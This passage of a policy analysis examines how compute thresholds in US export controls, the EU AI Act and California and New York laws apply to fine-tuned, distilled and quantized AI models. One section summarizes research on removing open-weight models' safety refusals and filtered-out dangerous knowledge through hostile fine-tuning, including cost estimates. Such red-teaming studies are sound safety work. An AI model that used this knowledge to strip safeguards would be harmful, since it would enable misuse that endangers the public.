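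If each generated token is used once for training, the full count is 8 operations per parameter per token, and leaving out generation lowers it by a quarter. That could have decided a close case. The Composer 2.5 figures imply that Cursor used about 3.3 × 10^25 operations on top of its Kimi base. If all of that had been reinforcement learning, and the figure included generation, leaving generation out would have brought it down to about 2.5 × 10^25, almost exactly the allowance. (The model's total was well below 10^26 either way.)

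Even if the attempts were classed as data collection, Technical Note 3 could still have included them in the count. They are unpublished data from a single model, since the note treats successive checkpoints as one model. Once they accounted for more than ten percent of the operations, the compute used to generate them counted. The ban on double counting would have kept the model's own earlier training from being added again.

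That ban also matters for the allowance. Suppose a company applies a little reinforcement learning to an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. After the first update, a private variant generates the attempts, and its training includes all the operations used to train the open base. If those operations could count as further training, nearly any reinforcement learning on a model of that size might have used up the allowance at once. BIS can hardly have intended this, so the open base's training must have been excluded from the allowance, even if a private teacher's training counted toward it.

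Another model often grades the attempts. A grade is a very small piece of data, sometimes a single number, but the student model learns from it, and the note does not specify whether this makes the grader a "data-generation model." If it does, a company that used a large closed model as a grader for more than ten percent of its training would have had to count that model's compute toward its own model's total. The question often doesn't arise for programming tasks, because ordinary software can run the code and check whether it works.

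### Adapters and quantization

BIS counted operations rather than the number of weights that change, which matters for adapters. The most common kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves a layer's table of weights unchanged and learns a correction to it, formed by multiplying two much thinner tables. A layer with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs has about 67 million weights. A LoRA adapter of rank 16, where the thin tables are 16 numbers wide, has about 262,000, or 0.4 percent as many.

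Training an adapter takes only about a third less compute than training all the weights, because the data and the error still pass through all the original weights. An exporter who applied the usual formula to the adapter's weights alone would have got an answer more than a hundred times too low. Technical Note 2 rules this out by requiring the count to cover forward and backward passes "for all relevant layers."

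With LoRA, a company could have trained on about 50% more tokens before using up the allowance. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the limit would have been about 89 trillion tokens instead of 60 trillion, and an ordinary project could not reach either figure.

Quantization usually involves no training. A developer rounds the weights to a smaller set of values, often after running sample text through the model to find the rounding that does the least damage. Running a million tokens through a model with 70 billion parameters takes about 1.4 × 10^17 operations, less than a hundred-millionth of the allowance. A private quantized copy of an open model would therefore have remained exempt.

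Quantizing a controlled model would not have released it from the controls. Quantization rounds the model's weights, but they still belong to a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. BIS made this explicit only for weights produced abroad, but it had no obvious reason to treat American ones differently. Some developers continue training while simulating the rounding, so that the model learns to compensate. Those operations would have counted like any other fine-tuning.

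### How large post-training has become

When BIS wrote the rule, many researchers thought that training after the initial run added little compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, gives this as a reason to leave fine-tuning out of regulatory thresholds altogether, and adds that fine-tuning compute is impractical to measure because many downstream developers repeatedly fine-tune the same model. The exception it mentions is a small robotics model whose fine-tuning took about twice as much compute as its pre-training. Pistillo and Villalobos compare three families of fine-tuned language models with their base models, and in all three, fine-tuning took less than 10 percent as much compute as the original training.

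Cursor's figures from 2026 are much higher. Its own training used about three times as much compute as training the Kimi base for Composer 2, and between five and six times as much for Composer 2.5. Later training can therefore be the larger part of the total, but these models are unusual because their base took little compute to train. The leading developers may divide their compute differently, and few developers publish a breakdown.

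*The H20 Problem*, by the Washington think tank IFP, points out that when the US government designed its chip controls, inference (running a trained model) was a small part of developing an advanced model. Developers now use inference chips to generate synthetic data and carry out reinforcement learning.

BIS's count would have handled this shift better than a count limited to pre-training. A company could not have stayed under the threshold by following a short initial run with very long reinforcement learning, provided it counted the model's attempts. The operations a finished model uses to answer customers did not count, however long it reasons before replying.

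### Who could have checked the figures

Only the developer was likely to have most of the numbers. It knew how many parameters the model had and how many tokens it was trained on, and its records would have shown which chips it used and for how long. Nobody can calculate the number of operations from a file of weights, because the file shows the model's size but not how much data it was trained on.

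A cloud provider could at least have worked out an upper limit on a customer's training compute from the chip-hours rented. Even at an Nvidia H800's theoretical peak for 16-bit arithmetic, 2.5 × 10^25 operations take about 7 million chip-hours. A customer that had rented fewer could not have exceeded the allowance with its own training on that provider's chips. With 8-bit arithmetic, which is about twice as fast, the threshold would fall to about 3.5 million chip-hours.

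This check fails when a customer trains on synthetic data. The 10^24 operations of further training in the example above would take about 800,000 chip-hours at 35 percent of peak speed. The provider would have seen a fairly modest job and could not have known that its customer was training on the output of a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. Under red flag 28, providers were still expected to recognize when they were helping to train a controlled model. WilmerHale warned that providers might be held liable under a strict liability provision, which a provider could violate without intending to.

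A company that trains a student model on answers bought through an API can count the tokens it receives, but it usually does not know how large the teacher model is, how many operations each answer took or how much compute went into training the teacher. The teacher's developer knows all of this, but not what share of the student's training used its answers. Technical Note 3 required both sets of figures, but it did not oblige either company to share them and gave no instructions for an exporter who lacked them.

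Patel and colleagues expected the count to be "technically challenging at best and infeasible at worst," partly because it is difficult to know how efficiently a chip is working when it generates text. This is a serious problem for anyone who must estimate operations from chip-hours. It is less serious for a developer that runs the teacher model itself, because it can multiply the number of tokens generated by twice the number of parameters in use. The note was therefore probably workable for a company distilling its own models but close to unworkable for one using somebody else's.

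Casper and colleagues propose a more practical arrangement for such cases. Developers could use reasonable estimates, based for example on the market price of compute, but would have to justify them in an itemized report that regulators could audit. Casper and colleagues also recommend a separate spending threshold, because a company that doesn't know how much compute was used to generate the answers it bought will still have the invoices.

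BIS had some means of inspection. The guidelines reproduced by AGORA required data centers with validated end user status to report their chips twice a year, keep records for five years and cooperate with audits. BIS could have used the chip reports to estimate how much training a facility could do, but not how much it had done. The records mattered more because these operators had to limit some of their fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned a controlled model outside the nineteen listed destinations, or for a customer based outside them, they could use at most 25 percent of the operations used to train the original model. For a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, the limit was 5 × 10^25. An operator could apply the limit only if it knew how many operations the original training had used.

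For companies without that status, BIS would have relied largely on the developer's own figures, whether the company classified its model itself or asked BIS to classify it.

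## Whether fine-tuning compute tracks capability and risk

Even an accurate count of fine-tuning compute would have measured only how much further training a derivative had received. BIS used that amount to decide when a private derivative had changed enough from its published base to need a license. This makes sense if models with more fine-tuning are generally more capable or more dangerous than models with less. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the connection is weak for small amounts of training and probably stronger for very large ones.

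### The case for counting

Heim and Koessler give the fullest defense of compute as a regulatory measure in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They argue that more training compute goes with lower loss, meaning the model better predicts data it has not seen, and that lower loss tends to go with greater capability. They also argue that greater capability brings more risk, because a more capable model can do more harm if misused and because more people come to rely on it. They concede that all three correlations are imperfect, which makes compute "a very crude proxy" for risk.

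They also point to practical advantages. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, which was one of BIS's reasons for choosing it, and a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the model. A compute threshold is also hard to evade, because using less compute usually makes the model worse, whereas a developer could deliberately lower a benchmark score without losing much real ability. Finally, training cost rises with compute. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing costs about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, so a high threshold spares small companies and universities.

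Most of this applies to fine-tuning too, except the link between compute and loss, because the scaling laws behind it describe pre-training. Heim and Koessler see no empirical basis for adding later training to the compute count. They cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can help a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, although fine-tuning usually takes only about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training. An operation used for fine-tuning can therefore add far more capability than one used for pre-training, or far less, depending on what the developer does with it.

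BIS's approach is easiest to justify for very large runs. A company that used the whole allowance of 2.5 × 10^25 operations on Llama 3.1 405B would raise the model's total training compute by about two-thirds. If it used them for continued pretraining, it would be doing much the same thing as the original developer, so the scaling laws should apply at least roughly.

### Small fine-tunes that improve reasoning

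In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed how much a very small fine-tuning run can do. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning from one of Google's Gemini models. The training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or about 7 chip-hours. They tested the model on the 30 problems from a 2024 high-school mathematics competition, 500 other mathematics problems, and doctorate-level science questions.

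| Model | Reasoning examples | Competition problems | Other mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Not available | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| s1, fine-tuning only | 1,000 | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| s1 with control of thinking time | 1,000 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| Distilled DeepSeek-R1 model | 800,000 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| OpenAI o1 | Not available | 74.4% | 94.8% | 77.3% |

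The third row includes a technique that makes the model stop thinking early or continue for longer. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) attributes most of the apparent benefit of longer thinking to the lower scores the model gets when its thinking is capped, and finds that pushing a model to continue can make it waver between answers. This criticism does not apply to the second row, where fine-tuning alone took the model from 8 correct competition answers to 15.

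The choice of examples mattered more than their number. Muennighoff and colleagues found no substantial gain from training on their full pool of 59,000 examples instead of the chosen 1,000. When they picked 1,000 examples at random, or the 1,000 with the longest reasoning, scores on the competition problems were around 30 percent lower on average. Longer examples take more operations to train on, so the model trained on the longest ones used more compute than the model trained on the chosen 1,000 but performed worse.

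With DeepSeek's distilled models, by contrast, 800 times as many examples produced a better score. The distilled model was still well behind o1 on science, which requires broad knowledge as well as reasoning. These small runs probably improved the use of knowledge already in the base model and added little new knowledge.

### Weakening the safeguards of open models

Fine-tuning can make a model more dangerous without making it more capable, because it can make the model more likely to help with something harmful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) supports BIS's point that the safeguards against such help are easier to remove when the weights are public.

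Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make a model's safeguards withstand hostile fine-tuning. According to *TamperBench* (2026), which tests 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, developers often report that their defenses survive thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, where a step is one update of the weights. When other researchers test the same defenses, the best last only several hundred steps.

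A more durable approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, and for some of them first filtered out documents on biology topics that could help someone make a weapon. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects and much worse on proxy questions for dangerous biology. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of fine-tuning meant to restore the knowledge, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training.

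O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information that a user supplied with the question, and that none of their defenses withstood supplied information and fine-tuning together.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases from the training data rather than whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was no better at predicting medical text than a model trained on unfiltered data with one seven-thousandth of the compute. Restoring the lost ability took 13 times as many tokens as undoing a leading method for making a trained model forget.

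That 7,000-fold gap also makes it harder to infer a particular danger from total compute. Two models with the same total can differ on the subject a regulator cares about as much as if one had been trained with thousands of times more compute.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) reported less encouraging results in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They tested models trained on protein sequences instead of text, with viral proteins filtered out of the training data. Filtering lowered performance on viral proteins and worked better in larger models, but further training restored the lost performance at every size. For the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, this cost less than $80. They estimate that undoing the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100, assuming someone already had suitable data and knew how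 to fine-tune a model. They measured how well the models predicted the properties of viral proteins, and they make no claim about how much that would help anyone cause harm.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tried to find out how dangerous fine-tuning could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker with strong technical skills and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, who could not build such a model from scratch. They trained one version to stop refusing requests, one to be as good as possible at biology, and one for hacking. They compared these with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

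The refusals were easy to remove. The model's refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and its general abilities stayed intact.

In biology, the fine-tuned model improved substantially, partly because it stopped refusing and partly because it learned to use a web browser better. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and scored lower on the others. On tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek-R1.

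Training for hacking raised scores on professional-level challenges only slightly, within the margin of error, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses that had little to do with security. The model managed its time badly, misused its tools or abandoned promising ideas too early, and specialized training did not fix these problems. This is good evidence for the view behind the allowance, that a modest amount of fine-tuning cannot turn a middling model into an outstanding one.

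According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned versions fell short of "High" capability in biology and cybersecurity, the level at which OpenAI requires stronger safeguards. The result may understate what an attacker could do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and that they did not try restoring the biology documents OpenAI had filtered out. They also did not fine-tune the rival open models, so those may have been closer to gpt-oss than the comparison suggests. The finding also covers only a mid-2025 model, and Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued.

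### The experiments measured against the allowance

None of these projects would have come close to using up the allowance.

| Further training | Estimated operations | Share of 2.5 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| s1 (Muennighoff and colleagues) | 8.6 × 10^18 | 1 in 2.9 million |
| *Deep Ignorance*, longest attack (O'Brien and colleagues) | 1.3 × 10^19 | 1 in 2 million |
| Largest protein model (Maiwald and colleagues) | 1.4 to 2.4 × 10^19 | 1 in 1.8 million to 1 in 1 million |
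| Distilled DeepSeek-R1 model, per pass through the data | 7.7 × 10^20 | 1 in 32,000 |
| gpt-oss, assumed attacker's budget (Wallace and colleagues) | 3 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^24 | 1 to 25 percent |

The figure for s1 assumes that the chips ran at 35 percent of their peak speed. The figures for *Deep Ignorance* and the DeepSeek model come from the usual formula, with 5,000 tokens per example assumed for the DeepSeek model. Maiwald and colleagues report their own count. The last row is the roughest estimate because OpenAI did not publish the number of operations it used. It assumes a budget of $1 million to $10 million, a price of $2 per chip-hour, and chips running at 15 to 35 percent of peak speed. The budget is that of the attacker OpenAI imagined, and OpenAI itself may have spent more or less.

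A lower limit would not have helped much. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, has proposed banning post-training runs above 10^23 operations. That limit is 250 times lower than BIS's allowance, but the first four projects in the table still fall far below it.

These models were all small, and undoing a safeguard in a large one should take more compute. Maiwald and colleagues needed at most about 0.4 percent of the compute they had used to pretrain their largest model. For an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, the same share would be 8 × 10^23, or about 3 percent of the allowance. The share would have to be more than 12.5 percent to exceed the allowance. Nobody knows whether it stays the same for a model that large. It rose with model size in their experiments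 but fell in Rathi and Radford's, perhaps because Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of data, while Rathi and Radford trained larger models on more.

The allowance therefore could not have separated dangerous derivatives from harmless ones. It was a better measure of how hard a derivative is to replace. If an American company spends $100 on fine-tuning an open model, refusing it a license achieves little, because the foreign customer can download the same base model and spend $100 too. Refusing a license achieves more when the derivative took $40 million of computing, because few customers could repeat the work.

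This defense doesn't cover cases where the scarce input is something other than chips. Training s1 on its 1,000 examples took little compute, but choosing those examples required skill. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their biology data probably took more expertise than a novice has. A company with rare data or specialists could use a millionth of the compute allowance to make a derivative that outsiders would struggle to copy, then export the private weights without a license under ECCN 4E091.

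### Hooker's criticism of compute thresholds

The computer scientist Sara Hooker objects to compute thresholds in general, calling them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). One of her arguments is that smaller models keep overtaking larger ones. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best daily score for a model with up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39 percent to about 77 percent in two years. Aya 23 8B easily outperformed BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters. Better data, better training methods and access to tools account for much of this progress, and some of them add almost nothing to the compute count.

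Hooker also argues that nobody has justified the particular numbers. Researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale, so a regulator cannot know where to set a threshold. A 2023 US executive order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models, and one model soon exceeded it sixfold without clearly posing a new kind of risk. An operation count also does not distinguish between two models trained with the same number of operations when only one has learned to refuse dangerous requests.

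Heim and Koessler accept much of this but think Hooker misjudges what thresholds are for. They argue that regulators should use compute as a first filter to pick out the few models that deserve a closer look, then test those models to decide what the developer has to do. They think cruder measures should trigger lighter obligations. They also expect the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust.

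This is a reasonable answer for a rule that requires a company to notify the government or run tests. It is much weaker for ECCN 4E091, which tied a license requirement directly to the compute count. Heim and Koessler accept a few precautionary measures based on compute alone, and protecting a model's weights could be one. But they want regulators to be able to lift such measures when a model turns out to be harmless, and BIS provided no test a company could use to show that its model was harmless.

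The later figures also show little sign of the expected gradual adjustment. Kimi K2.5, for example, matched Grok 4 with a tiny fraction of the training compute. The number of models above a fixed compute threshold also keeps growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 81 models would exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028.

Hooker would replace fixed numbers with a threshold that adjusts automatically to a percentile of the models released each year, and would combine compute with other measures in a risk index. A percentile would limit the number of regulated models. But the status of an exporter's planned model would then depend on what everyone else released that year, and BIS had taken care to avoid that sort of uncertainty in Note 2.

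### Compute spent when the model is used

Training compute also leaves out the computing a model does while answering. Reasoning models generate long chains of intermediate steps, and they often do better when given longer to think. The philosopher Toby Ord argued that this could "derail" the use of training thresholds. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a later version of the argument published by the research institute GovAI, says more cautiously that fast growth in this kind of computing could "potentially undermine" them. *The Inference Gap*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, describes how a developer could get around a threshold by keeping a training run below it and making up the difference when the model runs.

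Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, tested the argument on published benchmark results. The study, done on a MIRI fellowship, finds that extra thinking brings diminishing returns and eventually stops helping, and that models with more training score higher at any given amount of thinking. To score 70 percent on a set of hard science questions, models trained with about 10^25 operations needed some 111,000 tokens. Models with a tenth of the training needed 1.6 million, about 14 times as many. (Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25 times.)

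The two sizes of gpt-oss fit the pattern. The larger model took nine times as much training and scored higher at every reasoning level. It also gained about five times as much per additional token on a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on another test.

More thinking time can replace some training, up to a limit, but each further replacement takes more compute. The limit is rising because newer models can use more tokens before their scores level off. Ruiloba Portilla is more worried that developers will have models think at length to produce training data for better models of the same size. Such data is getting cheaper to produce, as the cost of running one broad set of tests at a given level of performance has been falling about 73-fold a year.

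The objection has less force for the fine-tuning allowance than it first appears, because anyone can run the published base model for longer too. Thinking time alone therefore does not set a private derivative apart from its base, but it makes a difference when fine-tuning teaches a model to use the time well. Muennighoff and colleagues had the original Qwen model answer each question up to 64 times and took the most common answer, and it still scored below s1. A few chip-hours of training had made the later computing more effective, and the rule counted only the training. In OpenAI's biology tests, by contrast, taking a vote among answers from several copies of the model brought no improvement.

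### Testing what a model can do

An alternative is to test each model for the abilities that cause concern. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that capabilities are a better proxy for risk than compute is, and are easier to assess than risk itself because risk estimates are still highly unreliable. With capability tests, the rule could have covered a dangerous model fine-tuned with little compute and exempted a harmless one fine-tuned with a lot.

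Unlike a compute count, such tests cannot be run before training, so a developer would not know in advance whether it could export the resulting model.

A low test score is also weak evidence that a model lacks dangerous capabilities. When Wallace and colleagues gave the released version of gpt-oss a set of free-response questions about biological threats, it scored zero because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, it scored above the experts' baseline of about 20 percent. For this reason, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats ordinary tests as a lower bound on what a malicious user could do with an open model, and calls on developers to test a maliciously fine-tuned version before release.

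The test questions can also produce misleading scores. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer on a widely used multiple-choice test of hazardous biology gives a score of 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. They had to discard the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. Most tests also use harmless stand-ins for the dangerous task, and the results can depend on which test the evaluator picks. An exporter facing criminal penalties would want a more reliable measure.

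No one could realistically test every derivative model. Heim and Koessler suggest repeating tests periodically and whenever a model has changed enough to count as a new family.

Regulators might base the fine-tuning allowance on a worst-case test of the base model. If a developer showed that skilled, hostile fine-tuning with a given amount of compute did not make its model dangerous, a regulator could exempt derivatives up to that amount and examine those above it more closely. The allowance would then rest on evidence about a particular model instead of a uniform quarter of the threshold. However, a company with better data than the testers had could still make the model dangerous while staying within the allowance. The original developer would also have to report how much compute the test used, which OpenAI did not do for gpt-oss.

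## How EU and state laws treat modified models

Like BIS, the European Union, California and New York have had to decide how much a company can change someone else's model before it becomes responsible for the result. They also rely mainly on counting compute. Under the export rule, a company that exceeded the threshold needed a license to send its weights abroad. The EU and state laws instead impose duties such as assessing a model's risks or publishing information about it, and none requires a license to transfer weights.

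### The EU's one-third test

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that develops the model and offers it in the EU under its own name. The Act does not specify when someone who modifies the model becomes a provider too. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill this gap. A modifier becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the following as a sign of such a change:

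F > B/3

As before, B is the compute that went into the base model and F the compute that went into the further training.

A modifier above this line must document its changes, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its new training data, but it does not have to do the same for the original model. If the original is a model with "systemic risk," which the Act presumes of any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations, the modified version counts as one too. Its provider must then also notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The Commission's reason is that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. Unlike an exporter under ECCN 4E091, the provider can argue that its model is not among the most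 advanced and should not be classified as having systemic risk.

A modifier that neither knows nor can estimate B, the compute used to train the original model, uses a fallback of one third of the Commission's threshold for that kind of model. This is 3.3 × 10^24 operations if the original has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 if it does not. The fallback can be much stricter than the usual test of one third of B. If the original was trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, a third is 6.7 × 10^25, twenty times the fallback. A developer that keeps its compute secret can therefore leave those who modify its model with a much lower threshold. The higher fallback also depends on a Commission threshold that Bertuzzi (2026) called outdated in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. As of April 2026, the Commission had not committed to changing it.

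The guidelines settle some of the counting questions that BIS left open. When a developer assesses whether its model has systemic risk, it must include the compute used to generate unpublished synthetic data, including answers it discarded. It can leave out the compute used to train a model that grades answers or a teacher model, even when the student is small and the teacher is very large and private. Technical Note 3 required the opposite for teacher models.

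The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, but they do not bind courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission is not quite consistent about how firm the one-third threshold is. The guidelines call it "indicative," while the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original model's training compute. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) advises companies that the broader test of significant change still applies below the threshold. It suggests that cautious companies document every modification, and notes that most would want such records anyway.

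The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. According to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but the changes described in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) do not affect how the Act treats those who modify models.

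When the Commission wrote the guidelines, it expected few modifications to reach a third of the base model's training compute. Cursor used an estimated 3.3 × 10^25 operations to train Composer 2.5 from a base model that had taken an estimated 5.9 × 10^24. Cursor's training was therefore roughly 17 times the limit, and more than three times the amount at which the Act presumes systemic risk. If Cursor offers the model in the EU, and a coding model is versatile enough to count as general-purpose, Cursor has the full set of duties for a model that the export rule would not have controlled.

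A company can become a model's provider without doing any training. If the original developer has clearly ruled out use of its model in the EU, and another company builds the model into a product and sells it there, the Commission regards the second company as the model's provider.

### California's vetoed bill

California's legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 1047* in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model and become its developer.

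That company would have had to write a safety protocol, be able to shut the model down, hire an outside auditor every year and assess whether the model could help cause mass casualties or comparable harm. It could not have released the model if the risk was unreasonable.

Below the line, the original developer would have kept much of the responsibility. It had to take reasonable care that derivatives of its model did not pose unreasonable risks, including derivatives made by strangers. (The bill has an odd gap here. Read literally, a fine-tuned copy was a "derivative" only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, although an unmodified copy always was. This was probably a drafting error.)

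The $10 million condition would have mattered more as computing prices fell. At $2 per chip-hour and 35 percent utilization, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $48 million, so the compute threshold would have decided most cases at first. If the price of computing fell to a fifth of that, a company could have passed that threshold for less than $10 million and avoided the developer's duties; the export rule had no minimum spending condition.

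### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's next attempt, SB 53, was milder. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law has no separate threshold for fine-tuning. It covers "frontier models" trained with more than 10^26 operations, including operations used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications (enacted text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025).

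A frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, with details such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They decide for themselves in that framework when they have changed a model enough to need a new report.

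The law is less clear when one company trains the base model and another modifies it. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reads the 10^26-operation threshold as cumulative across initial training and later modifications. But the law defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much compute to train the model. If one company publishes a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 2 × 10^25, the result is a frontier model on the cumulative reading. Yet neither company has used 10^26 operations, so perhaps nobody has to report on it. A court could avoid this by counting the base model's compute toward the modifier's total, since the definition refers back to the cumulative count, but the wording supports either reading.

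New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, and signed an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original version covered models that cost more than $100 million in compute and took more than 10^26 operations, as well as any model distilled from one of them. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendment removed the cost condition and the distillation clause and adopted California's definition almost word for word. The law firm Davis Polk reads the amended act as counting compute from both the original training and later training of a preceding model.

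Dropping the distillation clause matters for small models. Under the original wording, a student model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations on a frontier model's answers could have counted as a frontier model. Its own training used only a twentieth of the current threshold.

### Federal opposition to the state laws

Hochul signed the original act shortly after President Trump issued an executive order meant to limit state regulation of AI, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. An analysis on Mondaq says federal agencies might argue in court that the New York law effectively dictates how developers manage their models everywhere, and that its disclosure duties compel them to speak. The First Amendment complaint in the encryption cases was the opposite, that the government had kept people from publishing.

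AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* also lists the administration's National Policy Framework for AI among the efforts to override state laws. An executive order or policy framework cannot override them without an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. SB 53 already allows California to let developers meet its incident-reporting duty by following a comparable federal standard. A state department must also review the law's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and align them with federal ones where that suits the law's purpose.

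### Two modified models compared

Suppose a company takes an open model trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, about the figure for Llama 3.1 405B, and fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10^25. It keeps the weights private and sells access to the model in the EU, California and New York. A second company does the same with an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, adding 4 × 10^25. The table assumes that R was no higher than 10^26 and uses the same computing prices as above. At those prices, the costs of training the second base model and of fine-tuning it both exceed SB 1047's dollar limits.

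| Law | Status in December 2026 | 3.8 × 10^25 plus 2 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^26 plus 4 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule | Repealed | No license needed | License needed to export the weights |
| EU AI Act and guidelines | Enforceable | Modifier is a provider, with systemic-risk duties (53% of base) | Modifier is probably not a provider (20% of base) |
| SB 1047 | Vetoed | Not covered | Modifier is a developer, with its own safety duties |
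| SB 53 | In effect | Not covered | Frontier model, but modifier may not be a frontier developer |
| RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Not covered | Frontier model, with a similar doubt about the modifier |

The EU test gives the opposite result from the export rule and SB 1047 in both cases. It covers the smaller project but not the larger one, even though the larger one uses twice as much further training and four times as much in total.

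These results also differ in seriousness. The first company can keep selling its model in the EU while it meets its duties, and the Act doesn't stop it from sending the weights to Brazil. The second company would have needed BIS's approval to send the weights there. A badly placed threshold therefore does more harm in a licensing rule. SB 1047 came closest to licensing because it would have forbidden some releases, but developers would have judged the risk themselves without needing an official's approval first.

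### A fixed amount or a share of the original

The European Commission and California both changed the type of compute threshold they used for modified models. The Commission's April 2025 draft set a fixed threshold of about 3 × 10^21 operations, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*, but the Commission later chose a share of the original model's compute. An earlier version of California's SB 1047, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, set the threshold at 25 percent of the original model's compute, and a later version used a fixed threshold. BIS's 25 percent was a share of R, not of the base model's compute.

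The Commission chose a share to treat large and small models equally. The usual formula shows why. If a model has N parameters, its developer trained it on D tokens, and a modifier trains all of it on d more, then

F/B = (6 × N × d) ÷ (6 × N × D) = d/D

Because the size of the model cancels out, the test is whether the modifier used more than a third as much text as the original developer. For both Llama 3.1 405B and Kimi K2, that is about 5.2 trillion tokens. A fixed limit of 2.5 × 10^25 operations would allow about 10 trillion tokens for Llama and 130 trillion for Kimi K2, over eight times as much as Moonshot originally used to train it. A company could therefore remake a small model almost completely and stay under a fixed limit.

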